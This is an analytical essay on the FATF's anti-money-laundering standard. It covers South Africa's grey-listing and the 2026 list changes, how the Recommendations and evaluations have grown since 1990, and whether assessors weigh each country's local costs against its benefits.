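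The EU and the UK acted even later. The European Commission added South Africa to the EU's high-risk list in May 2023. In October 2023 the FATF raised South Africa's ratings on 18 of the 20 Recommendations where the country had fallen short. About six weeks later, in December, the UK Treasury added South Africa to the British list. De Koker concludes that the timing does not reflect genuine concern about risk. The EU and the UK could answer that the October re-ratings dealt with laws, and that South Africa still had to show results such as more investigations and prosecutions. That would explain why they kept their warnings after the laws improved, but not why they waited so long to issue them.

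The FATF removed South Africa from its grey list on 24 October 2025, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). South Africa had been on the list for two years and eight months.

The average estimates give only a rough idea of what grey-listing cost South Africa, whose economy produces about $400 billion a year, or $100 billion a quarter. Lagarda and Verastegui's range would imply $1.3–2.6 billion less foreign capital in a quarter around the listing, and Kida and Paetzold's estimate would imply about $7.6 billion less. These are averages over many countries, most of them with smaller financial systems, so South Africa's actual loss could have been quite different. South Africa also had its worst year of power cuts in 2023, which gave investors another reason to stay away,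 so comparing capital flows before and after the February 2023 listing would not isolate its effect.

South Africa passed its two main laws before the FATF listed it, so they can't have been a response to money leaving after the listing. Fear of being listed is a more plausible explanation for the laws, although the government may have wanted some of the reforms for its own reasons. After the listing, South Africa was mainly under pressure to show results under laws it already had.

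### The list after October 2026

At the plenary that ended on 30 October 2026, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and added no countries. Monaco had been on the list for about two years. To meet the FATF's demands, it created an offence of "presumed money laundering" to make prosecution easier, and its convictions rose from three in 2021 to 28 in 2025, according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*. Those figures start three years before the listing, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to it.

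Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, said that removal from the grey list would help attract investment and make international transfers easier. Politicians have an interest in saying so, but the statement also shows how they think being listed harms a country.

Sky News Arabia counted 18 countries and territories still on the grey list. They include Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen and the British Virgin Islands. None of these is an FATF member in its own right. The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for extra checks on business with Myanmar. It has warned Myanmar that it will consider countermeasures if the country does not make further progress by February 2027.

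Vietnam received the sharpest warning of any country on the grey list. The FATF expressed "significant concern" about Vietnam's pace of progress and said it would consider next steps unless it saw tangible improvements by the next plenary, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). The next plenary is in February 2027. When a country has made too little progress, the next step under the procedures is to call publicly for foreign banks to make extra checks, which would put Vietnam in the same position as Myanmar.

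## How the standard grows between evaluations

If the standard were fixed, fear of grey-listing would push a country to meet it but not to exceed it. The critics' case therefore also depends on their third premise, that the FATF keeps raising the standard, even for countries it has already evaluated.

### From drug money to terrorism and weapons, 1990–2012

The 1990 Recommendations dealt mostly with drug money and banks. Governments had to make it a crime to launder the proceeds of drug trafficking, but only had to consider extending the offence to other crimes. Banks and other financial institutions had to identify their customers and keep records for at least five years. Governments could either require banks to report suspicions that money came from crime or merely permit them to.

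In 1996 the FATF removed both choices. Governments now had to criminalize laundering money from serious crimes in general and make suspicious transaction reports compulsory.

The FATF next extended its standard to terrorist financing. In October 2001, within two months of the attacks on New York and Washington, it issued eight Special Recommendations. Governments had to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, and license or register the informal money-transfer businesses that many migrants use to send money home. Banks had to keep the sender's details attached to a wire transfer until it reached the recipient's bank. A ninth Special Recommendation, added in 2004, required governments to detect people carrying large amounts of cash across borders.

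The 2003 revision greatly widened the range of businesses with duties under the standard. Casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, notaries, accountants and firms that set up companies or trusts now had to identify their clients and, in many circumstances, report suspicions about them. Banks had to identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers and make extra checks on foreign politicians. Canada's federal law still leaves out lawyers, so the country has not fully carried out the revision 23 years later.

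In 2012 the FATF merged the nine Special Recommendations into the main list, which brought the total back to 40, but it also added duties. Governments now had to assess their own laundering risks, enforce United Nations financial sanctions against weapons programmes, and count tax crimes among the sources of laundered money. Banks had to identify domestic as well as foreign politicians among their customers, with extra checks where the risk was higher.

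### Crypto, company owners and payments, 2018–2025

Since 2012 the FATF has amended one or two Recommendations at a time instead of rewriting the whole list. Some of these amendments created as much work as a general revision.

In October 2018 the FATF extended Recommendation 15, which had covered banks' use of new technology, to virtual assets, its term for cryptocurrencies and similar tokens. In June 2019 it added an interpretive note, which is part of the standard and explains what a Recommendation requires. Governments must license or register the exchanges and other firms that hold or move virtual assets for customers, and must supervise them. The firms must identify their customers and report suspicious activity, much as banks do.

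The FATF then changed its rules on company ownership. Under the 2012 text, a government could either keep a register of beneficial owners or rely on records held elsewhere, such as by the companies themselves. In March 2022 the FATF amended Recommendation 24 to require a register or another mechanism that works as efficiently. It made related changes for trusts in February 2023.

In June 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 16, on payments. For cross-border payments between individuals above $1,000 or €1,000, banks will have to send a standard set of details about the sender and use tools that help catch fraud and misdirected payments, such as checks that the recipient's name matches the account. Countries have until the end of 2030 to put the changes into effect. A year after the revision, the FATF was still consulting the public on guidance for carrying it out.

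The requirement to send information with a payment shows how a duty can grow. It began in 2001 with the sender's details on a wire transfer, and the FATF added the recipient's details in 2012. In 2019 the FATF extended the requirement to virtual assets, where it is known as the Travel Rule, and in 2025 it added new checks. Each step was modest, but a bank that met the requirement in 2001 and has changed nothing since would fail it today.

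### What the 40 Recommendations contain

| | 1990 | 2004 | 2013 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 40 | 49 | 40 | 40 |
| Purpose | Money laundering | Also terrorist financing | Also financing of weapons of mass destruction | As in 2013 |
| Businesses with duties | Banks and other financial institutions | Also casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, notaries, accountants, and company and trust providers | As in 2004 | Also virtual-asset firms |
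| Crimes behind the money | Drug crimes; others optional | 20 categories of serious crime | Also tax crimes | As in 2013 |
| Ratings for each country | None | 49 | 51 | 51 |

The assessors' methodology breaks each Recommendation into criteria, the separate points a country must satisfy. Recommendation 15 had two criteria in 2013, and the virtual-asset rules raised that to 11. One of the nine new criteria extended twelve Recommendations (10 to 21), with some adjustments, to virtual-asset firms, while the number of Recommendations stayed at 40.

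The methodology that the FATF (2022) adopted for the current round and updated in February 2024 has 89 pages of criteria for grading laws and another 44 pages of material for grading results. The 40 Recommendations of 1990 filled only a few pages.

The number of pages or criteria measures burden only roughly. Some criteria take almost no effort to meet, and a longer text may only spell out what assessors already expected or offer governments an easier option. The list of businesses with duties is better evidence, because each addition imposed duties on people who previously had none. None of these revisions removed a whole class of business from the list, though the FATF has sometimes narrowed what a duty requires.

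### Grading results as well as laws

At first the FATF hardly graded anyone. Governments filled in a questionnaire, answering yes or no for each Recommendation. By 1993 members had decided these answers revealed too little, so they adopted a longer questionnaire and began sending experts on visits to other members. The evaluations that started in 2004 still concentrated on whether countries had the right laws and were applying them. A 2009 handbook for assessors included three pages on the kinds of information that might show whether a system worked.

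In its 2013 methodology, the FATF began grading countries on results, using 11 Immediate Outcomes, separately from technical compliance. It kept both sets of grades for the current round.

Strictly speaking, the second set of grades did not require governments to pass any new laws. But it pushed them to enforce the laws they already had, which made those laws more expensive. In the earlier example, a country would spend 10 units a year on a rule instead of 2.

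The same change also weakens one kind of pressure to pass laws. A country that has all the required laws but few convictions gains little by passing another, and its assessors are more likely to recommend better training for prosecutors. South Africa was in roughly this position after its listing. This is an improvement on the evaluations of the 2000s for anyone worried about ever-broader rules, but it may place a heavier total burden on a poor country, because training competent investigators is harder than passing laws.

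### How a revision reaches a country that has already passed

Under its October 2024 procedures, the FATF judges a country whose report is due at an October plenary by the standard as it stood on 1 July of the previous year. It adopted its reports on the United States and Mexico in October 2026, so it judged both by the standard of 1 July 2025.

Countries are expected to comply with revised FATF standards before their next evaluation. Under the procedures, a basic commitment of membership is that a country should comply, within three years of its report's adoption, with anything the FATF has revised since the date of its assessment. When the country submits its follow-up report, experts assess it on every revised Recommendation, including those on which it was already compliant or largely compliant.

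The FATF (2022) included this rule in the text it published two years before the round began, citing equal treatment and the protection of the international financial system. The equal treatment argument is a good one, because without the rule a country evaluated just before a revision could keep for years a grade earned on an easier test than its neighbour faced a few months later. But the rule also means that no government can treat a passing grade as permanent.

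The FATF adopted its report on Canada in June 2026 but graded the country by the standard as it stood on 1 March 2025. The amendment to Recommendation 6 that protects humanitarian aid came in June 2026, so experts should reassess Canada on that Recommendation in about 2029, whatever its current grade. The same process therefore applies to amendments that narrow the rules as well as those that broaden them. The payments revision of June 2025 also came after the March 2025 date, but countries have until the end of 2030 to apply it, so it presumably will not count against Canada in 2029.

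Countries outside the FATF face much the same duty. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that evaluates Bulgaria, Monaco and other European jurisdictions, has a similar but softer rule for its sixth round, under which members should "ideally" have made the changes within three years. Even on its lightest follow-up track, MONEYVAL checks compliance with revisions more closely than effectiveness. Members on that track assess their own progress on effectiveness, and nobody analyses what they submit. For revised parts of the standard, outside experts examine the member's laws and propose a new rating.

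Requirements can also tighten without an amendment. The plenary sometimes decides how assessors should interpret the standard or apply the methodology, and the FATF applies these decisions immediately to all later reports. It does not automatically reassess countries that have already passed. Follow-up experts may still reach a different conclusion from the original assessors, even when neither the law nor the standard has changed, as long as they explain why.

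The standard is more stable in one respect for the countries under the heaviest pressure. When the ICRG reviews a country at the end of its observation period, it uses the methodology from the start of that period, so a government trying to stay off the grey list knows which criteria it has to meet.

### Losing a grade without repealing anything

The virtual-asset rules show how a revision can undo a good rating. In 2017, Recommendation 15 had two criteria. A government could earn a rating of compliant if it had assessed the risks of new technologies and required its banks to do the same before launching new products. Two years later, the recommendation had 11 criteria, and the same laws met only two of them. If that government had done nothing about crypto exchanges, a follow-up review would probably have lowered its rating to partially compliant or non-compliant.

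The revision created a large gap between the standard and most countries' practice. As of April 2026, 51 of the 149 jurisdictions assessed were largely compliant with the FATF's crypto standard, according to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026). That was 34%, up from 29% a year earlier. The other 98 still fell short almost seven years after the interpretive note. This total includes both countries that lost a good rating and countries that never had one, so it can't be used to work out how many downgrades the revision caused.

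A country can also do a lot of work and still fall short, as Canada did on company ownership. The 2012 standard left registers of beneficial owners optional, so Canada's patchwork of registers and company records would have had a better chance of passing under it, though assessors often found such records unreliable.

### Six years instead of ten

Earlier rounds of evaluation lasted ten years on average, while the FATF (2022) methodology has a six-year cycle. A shorter cycle means that evaluators grade countries on a revision to the standard sooner, though it adds no duties by itself.

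If only full evaluations counted and revisions came at random times, the average gap between a revision and a country's next evaluation would be five years in a ten-year cycle and three years in a six-year one. Adding a follow-up review halfway through the six-year cycle cuts the average gap to 18 months and the longest to three years. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because countries also went through follow-up in earlier rounds.

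Most governments will feel the full effect of the shorter cycle only in the next round, if the FATF keeps to its timetable. Under its procedures, the FATF aims to schedule each evaluation five to 11 years after a country's last report, and Canada waited ten.

The three-year deadline is already in force. It is easier to meet for countries whose ministers can issue regulations quickly than for federations, where several legislatures may have to act. A government in a hurry may also copy a law that has satisfied assessors elsewhere, since designing one for its own economy takes longer and is more likely to lead to a poor grade. The deadline leaves little time to find out whether the copied law works before reviewers ask about it.

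### Why the standard grows

One explanation is that scandals attract more attention than the burden of new rules. After a terrorist attack or a leak about hidden companies, politicians are under pressure to show that they have acted. A new check takes a little time or money from each of millions of bank customers, few of whom will ever complain to a minister. The Special Recommendations of 2001 fit this account well. The beneficial-ownership rules fit less well, because the FATF did not amend Recommendation 24 until 2022, six years after the Panama Papers, the most famous leak about shell companies. A scandal may have put the subject on the agenda, but something else must have kept it there.

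That may have been the officials themselves. Delegates come largely from finance ministries, supervisors, financial intelligence units and law enforcement, and many of the same agencies supply the assessors. These officials see the cases in which a missing record let a criminal escape, but see much less of the customers who gave up on opening an account. The FATF consults banks and charities, but they have no vote.

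The consensus rule should slow the standard's growth, because any member can block an addition. But removing an existing duty also requires every member's agreement. Consensus would keep the standard stable if members proposed as many removals as additions, but they propose far more additions, so it grows.

The FATF's research programme helps explain the imbalance. Its three plenaries of 2026 approved reports on cyber-enabled fraud, offshore crypto firms, stablecoins (virtual assets designed to hold a steady value), terrorist financing through social media, underground banking, progress on the virtual-asset rules, decentralised finance and scam compounds, according to the FATF (February and June) and The Tribune (October). All eight deal with criminal methods or gaps in regulation. Such reports often end in recommendations, and an organisation that studies gaps will keep finding them. The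 work on financial inclusion under the Mexican presidency pushes in the opposite direction, but there was less of it.

Defenders of the FATF have a simpler explanation, that criminals change their methods. Giles Thomson, the FATF president, said in July 2026 that safeguards "must keep pace with technological change and ever-evolving criminal tactics", according to The Tribune's *FATF warns criminals exploiting gaps in virtual asset regulation* (2026). On this view, the standard has to grow just to cover the same share of criminal money. If launderers move a tenth of their business from banks to crypto exchanges and the rules still cover only banks, the standard covers a smaller share of that money even though no one has amended it.

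This explanation is convincing for virtual assets, which did not exist in 1990. It explains much less about company ownership, since criminals were hiding behind shell companies long before the FATF existed. In that case, the FATF had come to judge that its earlier rule had not worked. The scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin use the term "experimentalist governance" for arrangements in which members set broad goals, compare their results and revise the goals in light of experience. The move from questionnaires to visits, and later to grades for results, fits that description fairly well. But such learning could also lead the FATF to drop a failed rule, and in these cases it asked for more instead.

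Crime also changes partly in response to the rules. When banks began checking their customers, launderers had more reason to use lawyers, estate agents and casinos, and in 2003 the FATF extended the duties to those businesses. In the earlier model of small and large countries, laundering likewise moves to wherever enforcement is weaker. So the defenders can be right that each extension responds to a real change in criminal behaviour, even though the critics are right that the process has no natural end. Whether another extension is worthwhile depends on how much crime it prevents and how much it only moves elsewhere.

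Technology also lowers the cost of complying with rules. In 1990, requiring a bank to compare the recipient's name with the account on every foreign payment would have been absurd. Software now makes this check cheap enough for the FATF to ask for it. Even if criminals never changed their methods, falling costs would keep making new duties look reasonable.

### Virtual assets and fraud in 2026

The FATF's seventh update on virtual assets, published in July 2026, offers a current test of these explanations. It found that legislation was well ahead of practice (FATF, 2026). The Tribune reported that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed laws for the Travel Rule, up from 73% in 2025, but many were not yet supervising compliance effectively. The 83% is not directly comparable with the 34% that were largely compliant, because the two figures cover different groups and the Travel Rule is only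 one part of Recommendation 15. Still, the gap suggests that many governments have passed the law without doing the rest of what the standard requires.

In October the plenary agreed to a targeted review of virtual-asset rules with accelerated follow-up, rather than wait for the ordinary timetable, and will publish results in June and October 2027, The Tribune reported. A country that expected to discuss its crypto rules at a three-year follow-up could therefore face public findings eight months to a year after the decision.

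Under the earlier distinction, this is mostly pressure to catch up, because the review enforces duties from 2018 and 2019 and, as announced, adds no new ones. It also concentrates on jurisdictions with large virtual-asset sectors, which the FATF says account for about 97% of the global market. That focus favours the defenders' explanation, since a body that wanted more rules for their own sake would have had no reason to leave out places with little crypto trading.

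Decentralised finance is a less settled question, because software carries out the trades and loans and there may be no company for a government to license. The FATF has reported on the regulatory problems this creates, and on stablecoins that people send to one another without using an exchange. If it turned those reports into new criteria, it would extend the standard again while about two-thirds of jurisdictions still fell short of the existing one.

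Fraud is the main priority of the FATF's British presidency. Asianet Newsable's *FATF plenary in Mexico City declares war on global fraud epidemic* put losses from fraud at $1 trillion. Fraud has been on the FATF's list of serious crimes since 2003, so making it a priority creates no new offence. So far the FATF has mainly applied existing tools to it. In October, for example, it used its black-list statement on Myanmar to repeat its demand that the country deal with scam operations.

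The 2025 payments revision is the clearest case of fraud leading to a broader duty, and more may follow. The Tribune reported that the FATF plans a wider study with recommendations on using its "toolkit" against fraud. Every explanation of the standard's growth predicts some expansion here, because the victims are visible, the officials are keen, the technology is new and the crime has spread. The virtual-asset work will therefore be the better test of the critics' account, particularly whether the FATF waits for countries to carry out the 2019 rules before it writes more.

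## Whether evaluations count local costs and benefits

The critics' fourth premise is that nobody in the FATF's process weighs a rule's local costs against its local benefits. Assessors do look closely at each country's circumstances, and the FATF tells governments to match their controls to their risks. That spares countries some pointless rules, but even when a rule addresses a serious risk, its costs can still exceed its benefits.

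### What assessors weigh

In the February 2024 text of its methodology, the FATF tells assessors to begin with a country's risks and context. They consider which crimes produce dirty money there, whether terrorist groups raise funds there, how much money crosses its borders and how much of the economy runs on cash. They also consider the country's population, level of development, political stability and courts. They start from the government's own risk assessment but can reject its conclusions.

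Assessors class each part of the financial sector, and each other type of regulated business, as highly, moderately or less important. Gaps in more important sectors count for more. If a country has large banks and two small casinos, weak supervision of the casinos should have little effect on its grades.

None of these instructions requires assessors to estimate a rule's cost or compare it with the benefits. Assessors base a legal rating only on the criteria listed for each Recommendation, which do not include cost. The passage on penalties uses "proportionate" only to mean that a fine should fit the offence. Poverty or weak courts can help explain a low rating, but assessors apply one standard to every country, and such factors "should not be an excuse for poor or uneven implementation".

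The FATF amended its methodology again in October 2026, according to its *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022). That page still divides evaluations into technical compliance and effectiveness. A country could do well on both while spending far more than the results are worth.

Harm to bystanders appears in two places in the February 2024 text. One is the list of risk factors, which includes high rates of financial exclusion because people without bank accounts use cash that investigators struggle to trace. Exclusion therefore counts mainly as a sign of risk, even where strict identity checks have caused it, though a footnote reminds assessors that exclusion sometimes has causes unrelated to laundering.

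The other place is closer to a cost test. If an evaluation turns up credible evidence of unintended consequences, the country should show that its measures are proportionate to its risks. The only example given is disruption of legitimate charities, but the wording would let assessors raise other side effects. The test compares measures with risks rather than costs, but an assessor could use it to question a harmful rule.

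### Why risk is not the same as net benefit

The risk-based approach matches controls to risk. A bank might ask a diplomat's son who deposits $2 million where the money came from, but require little more than a name and a photograph to open an account for a farmer who saves $20 a month.

Suppose laundering through some sector does *H₀* of harm a year without a rule and *H₁* with it, and the rule costs *C*. The rule is worth having if

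*H₀ − H₁ > C*

The risk-based approach focuses mainly on *H₀*, the harm without the measure. Suppose laundering through casinos does 100 units of harm, and customer checks costing 10 would reduce it to 96. The checks would prevent 4 units of harm, for a net loss of 6. If laundering through mobile-phone wallets does 20 units of harm, and a payment limit costing 1 would reduce it to 15, the limit would produce a net gain of 4. Only the payment limit is worth having, even though laundering through casinos does five times as much harm.

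The approach still filters out some bad rules. Where *H₀* is close to zero, no rule can save much, so exempting low-risk businesses mostly removes rules that would have cost more than they saved. Under the methodology, a country can decide not to apply some Recommendations if it gives the assessors evidence that the risk is low, but a country that applies a rule does not have to show that the rule is worth its cost. A small government with few analysts may therefore find it easier to impose a useless rule than to justify an exemption.

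Where the FATF has identified an activity as higher risk and prescribed extra measures, a country must apply all of them and can vary only how far they go. A government that thought one of these measures expensive and ineffective could not drop it for that reason.

Simplified checks were also optional until recently. The February 2024 text provided that countries "may" permit them where risks were lower, so a government that demanded full documents from every farmer risked little in its evaluation. FinDev Gateway's *FATF Updates Guidance on Financial Inclusion and AML Measures* (2025) reports that the FATF strengthened Recommendation 1 in 2025 to encourage financial inclusion and proportionate controls. Countries must now allow and encourage simplified checks where risks are lower. The FATF also updated its guidance on bringing more people into banks, but assessors may use guidance only as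 background and cannot grade a country on it. The amended Recommendation should therefore matter more.

### What a good grade measures

Halliday, Levi and Reuter's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) was the first independent assessment of how the FATF, the IMF and other bodies rate countries. By then, more than 150 countries had been rated on whether they enacted laws, created agencies, prosecuted offenders and confiscated money. None of these government activities shows whether crime falls as a result, and the three scholars complained that the evaluators had never made clear what the system was meant to accomplish. They also thought the FATF treated its rules as if they had no costs, only benefits.

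The World Bank had carried out some of the evaluations, and its *Assessing the Assessors* called the criticisms valid for the Bank's work as well as the IMF's, but said they overlooked several years of reform. That reply was partly fair, because the 2013 methodology introduced grades for results, which dealt with the complaint that assessors only read statutes.

The new grades still rely largely on counts of investigations, convictions and inspections, and on the assessors' judgement of whether these fit the country's risks. If a country doubles its laundering convictions, its grade may rise even if drug dealing has not fallen. The New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol objected in 2018 that many of the FATF's "outcomes" are really activities.

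Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, said the United Kingdom had received "top-of-the-class marks" in its 2018 evaluation while remaining central to global money-laundering schemes, and he questioned the evaluation's relevance. One could answer that any financial centre of London's size will attract dirty money, and that weaker rules might have let in more. The grades don't show whether they would have, because nobody estimated how much dirty money there would have been under weaker rules.

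In *The Money Laundry*, Sharman tried to test the results directly by posing as a customer and asking firms around the world to sell him the untraceable shell companies that the standard forbids. He found them easier to form in large rich states than in small poor ones. In a larger experiment, *Global Shell Games* (2014), he, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in about 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and firms in tax havens did better than those in rich countries. The havens had been under heavy pressure to tighten their rules, so this is some evidence that pressure can change behaviour as well as legislation. It is also evidence that good overall grades did not stop firms in rich countries from selling anonymous companies.

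### Sharman's small states

Overall, Sharman judged that anti-money-laundering rules bring few benefits and high costs, which fall most heavily on poor countries. In a 2008 study for the Commonwealth Secretariat, he and the economist Percy Mistry had concluded that the costs exceeded the benefits in the small states of Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu.

Many of the costs of meeting FATF standards hardly shrink with the size of the country. Vanuatu, which then had around 200,000 people, needed a financial intelligence unit, supervisors and officials to answer the evaluators' questions, much as Canada did. Small banks have the same problem. In a 2020 study of 11 American banks, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that compliance made up about 2% of operating costs at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest. A poor country with a few small banks may therefore pay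 more for each dollar it protects.

Estimates like Sharman and Mistry's leave out benefits to other countries, which can be large. In the 1990s, for example, the Pacific island of Nauru licensed about 400 shell banks, which existed only on paper, and Russian officials alleged that tens of billions of dollars had passed through them. The FATF blacklisted Nauru in 2000 and removed it from the list in 2005, after it closed the shell banks. If even a small fraction of the alleged sum had passed through them, closing them probably benefited other countries far more than it cost Nauru in licence fees.

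Nauru's only ordinary bank then failed, and for years the islanders used almost only cash, but the standard still applied. Whatever Nauru spent in those years on rules for banks it did not have can have protected almost nobody, at home or abroad. An evaluation that counted costs would have treated this period very differently from the earlier one.

### Pol's estimate and its problems

Pol's 2020 article *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* is the most quoted attempt to compare global costs with results. He estimated that authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal money, and that compliance with the rules costs more than a hundred times that amount. In round numbers, criminals make $3 trillion a year, authorities recover $3 billion of it, and banks and other businesses spend $300 billion on compliance.

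All three figures are weak. The first rests on a UN estimate that criminal proceeds amount to 3.6% of world output, with a range of 2.3% to 5.5%. Estimates for single crimes are no more certain. In October 2026, FATF president Giles Thomson put the global cost of fraud at about $500 billion a year, according to The Tribune, while another report of the same meeting put losses at $1 trillion. The compliance figure is extrapolated from industry surveys and includes work that banks might do anyway to protect themselves from fraud. The recovery figure is uncertain because many countries keep poor records of what they confiscate.

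Other plausible figures change the ratio a great deal. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds. At that rate, authorities worldwide would recover $33 billion. If banks would also have spent half of the compliance money anyway, the cost would fall to $150 billion. Together, these generous assumptions reduce the cost from a hundred times the recoveries to about four and a half times.

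The more serious objection is that recovered money is the wrong measure of benefit. The rules are mainly meant to reduce crime, whereas confiscation moves money from criminals to the state or to victims. Pol's ratio does not count any crime the rules may deter by making its profits harder to enjoy, or the help that bank records give police in catching people for other offences.

If each dollar of criminal income does one dollar of harm, the rules would have to prevent $300 billion of crime a year to justify their $300 billion cost. Since criminals still make $3 trillion a year, crime would have to be about 9% lower than it would be without the rules. A reduction of that size is conceivable, but nobody has shown that the rules achieve it. The Dutch economist Joras Ferwerda reported in 2009 that countries with stronger anti-laundering policies, especially on international co-operation, had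 less crime. But countries with good financial police tend to have good ordinary police too, so we can't tell from his comparison how much of the difference came from the laundering rules.

Pol's ratio is therefore too unreliable to show that the system does more harm than good. It is better evidence that governments still don't know whether it does, after more than three decades of evaluations. Newer research has not filled this gap. Lagarda and Verastegui's 2026 paper, for example, measures what grey-listing costs a country, which helps governments estimate the penalty for refusing a rule but not judge whether the rule is good.

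### The poorest countries

The least developed countries are a group of more than 40 poor states, most of them in Africa, that the UN singles out for help. Thomson said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in these countries had received a low grade, meaning the countries had hardly achieved them. He presented the figure as a finding about the difficulties of lower-capacity countries.

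A country's low grade is weak evidence that the rules are useless, though critics could take it as proof. A rule that nobody enforces has not had a proper test. For example, a country may have a law against money laundering but no prosecutor who can read a company's accounts. Its low grade shows that the law isn't working there, but not whether the law could be very useful if competent prosecutors enforced it.

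Lack of capacity is a better explanation. De Koker observes that effectiveness often depends closely on a country's wealth, and warns that smaller economies may go on and off the grey list unless somebody pays for lasting institutions. FATF's methodology lists conditions that an effective system normally needs, including political stability, the rule of law and independent courts. Many of the poorest countries lack these conditions and will not gain them by passing a new anti-money-laundering law.

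But the standard arguably fits these countries badly. Much of it concerns banks, companies and the professionals who serve them, while in a very poor country most people may have no bank account and most trade may take place in cash. Training enough supervisors to raise such a country's grade for bank supervision might therefore affect only a small part of its economy. Staffing a financial intelligence unit can also take good accountants away from other work, such as auditing the health ministry. De Koker similarly complains that countries often have to divert scarce resources from other development goals to fix deficiencies that matter little to them or anyone else.

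The two explanations call for different remedies. Aid and training should raise the grades and reduce crime if capacity is all that is missing, but they may raise the grades without reducing crime by much if the standard fits badly. The 84% figure can't distinguish between these possibilities because it doesn't measure what happened to crime in the countries whose grades improved.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of these countries, left the grey list in October 2026, four years after the FATF put it there. According to The Tribune, Thomson said the country had become better at identifying and investigating terrorist financing. Armed groups, including one affiliated with Islamic State, have killed thousands of people in the east of the country, so the Congolese have an obvious interest in this work. The case for better company registers is much weaker in a country where few people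 do business through companies.

Poor countries might also benefit in fighting corruption. Despite Sharman's scepticism, he and the lawyer David Chaikin argued in 2009 that developing countries could use these expensive systems against officials who steal public money. A minister who takes $50 million usually wants to keep it abroad, and bank records are among the few ways to find it. But a corrupt government controls the unit that would search those records.

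Grades for the poorest countries would be more useful if assessors distinguished weaknesses that endanger the country's own people from those that endanger foreigners and those that matter only because they breach the standard. In October the plenary instead agreed on more support and a "proportionate, risk-based approach", without changing the standard.

### Banks, remittances and charities

In October 2021 the FATF published a short stocktake of the harm its standard might be doing. It covered four problems: de-risking, financial exclusion, undue pressure on charities, and human rights abuses, especially in legal proceedings. The FATF attributed most of them to governments and banks applying its rules wrongly, without enough attention to risk.

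This is only partly convincing, because a bank can understand the risk-based approach and still turn away good customers. It may be fined hundreds of millions of dollars for missing a launderer, but it loses only the fees when it refuses an honest customer. The bank doesn't count the customer's loss, and until 2025 the standard did little to make it do so.

Remittance companies, which send migrants' wages home, are an obvious target for this caution. In 2013 the British bank Barclays told about 250 of them that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the main channel for remittances to Somalia, where families relied on relatives abroad and had hardly any working banks. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction, and the two companies settled the following year. If Barclays had closed the account at once, many senders would presumably have turned to informal dealers or travellers carrying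 cash, and the authorities would have found it harder to trace the money.

Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found in 2020 that the number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018. Banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. Defenders of the FATF's standard can read that as evidence that it works, since banks were avoiding real risks. But low profits also led banks to cut these relationships, so the standard did not cause the whole fall. Honest importers in the countries that banks left bear some of the harm whatever the reason.

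Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams studied bank deposits in Colombia after the country tightened its anti-money-laundering controls in 2008. Deposits fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking, which suggests that the controls kept dirty money out of banks. But the banks that lost deposits then lent less in other places, and small legitimate firms invested less. An evaluator who looked only at deposits would have missed this harm and judged the reform a success.

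The damage to charities can be political. The FATF's charity rule dates from October 2001, when governments feared that terrorists were raising money through religious and relief organisations. Critics soon suspected governments of using it against their opponents. The civil-liberties group Statewatch examined several countries in a report on the rule and asked whether regulation had become repression. Evaluators had rated very few countries fully compliant, among them Egypt under Hosni Mubarak and Tunisia under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. Both governments tightly controlled independent organisations, and evaluators had no way to mark them down for it.

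In December 2020, shortly before an election, Uganda froze the accounts of two prominent civil-society groups over alleged terrorist financing. It lifted the freeze two months later. Uganda was on the grey list at the time, so its government could present the freeze as something the FATF wanted. But governments like Uganda's have never needed the FATF as an excuse to harass critics, and it is hard to say how many groups would have been better off without its rule on terrorist financing through charities. The FATF narrowed that rule in 2016 and 2023 so that countries would focus on charities at real risk of abuse.

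### The case for overriding local costs

A defender of the FATF could accept all of this and still object to judging the rules by each country's own costs and benefits. The harm from laundering often falls abroad, while the places that host dirty money earn fees from it. Their governments would report that strict rules cost more than they were worth locally, as Nauru could truthfully have done in 1999. If every country could drop rules that failed its own test, the worst havens would find it easiest to justify dropping them.

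This argument is particularly strong for scam compounds, where criminals force captive workers to defraud strangers online. Victims had come forward in more than 100 jurisdictions, Thomson said, according to The Tribune, so a country that hosts a compound bears only a small part of the harm. In Thailand, stolen money can leave the financial system in three to five minutes, while victims take an average of 20 hours to realise they have been cheated. By then, their police usually need records from banks in another country, and those records may have no value to that country.

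Defenders can also point out that costs are easier to count than benefits. Banks know what they pay their compliance staff, but nobody can count the crimes the rules deterred. Thomson estimates that about 70% of scam victims never report the crime, so even most of the frauds that do happen go uncounted. Good rules might fail a strict test because nobody could record their benefits.

These are good reasons not to leave the test to each country, but weaker reasons to have no test at all. The FATF could estimate the worldwide costs and benefits of a new rule when it writes it, and revisit the estimate after a few years. Uncertain figures would be enough for many decisions. A rule that costs $10 billion and might prevent between $30 billion and $100 billion of harm is worth having anywhere in that range. The FATF already asks banks and charities to comment on its drafts, but they have an incentive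 to stress their own costs, and someone would still have to compare those costs with the benefits.

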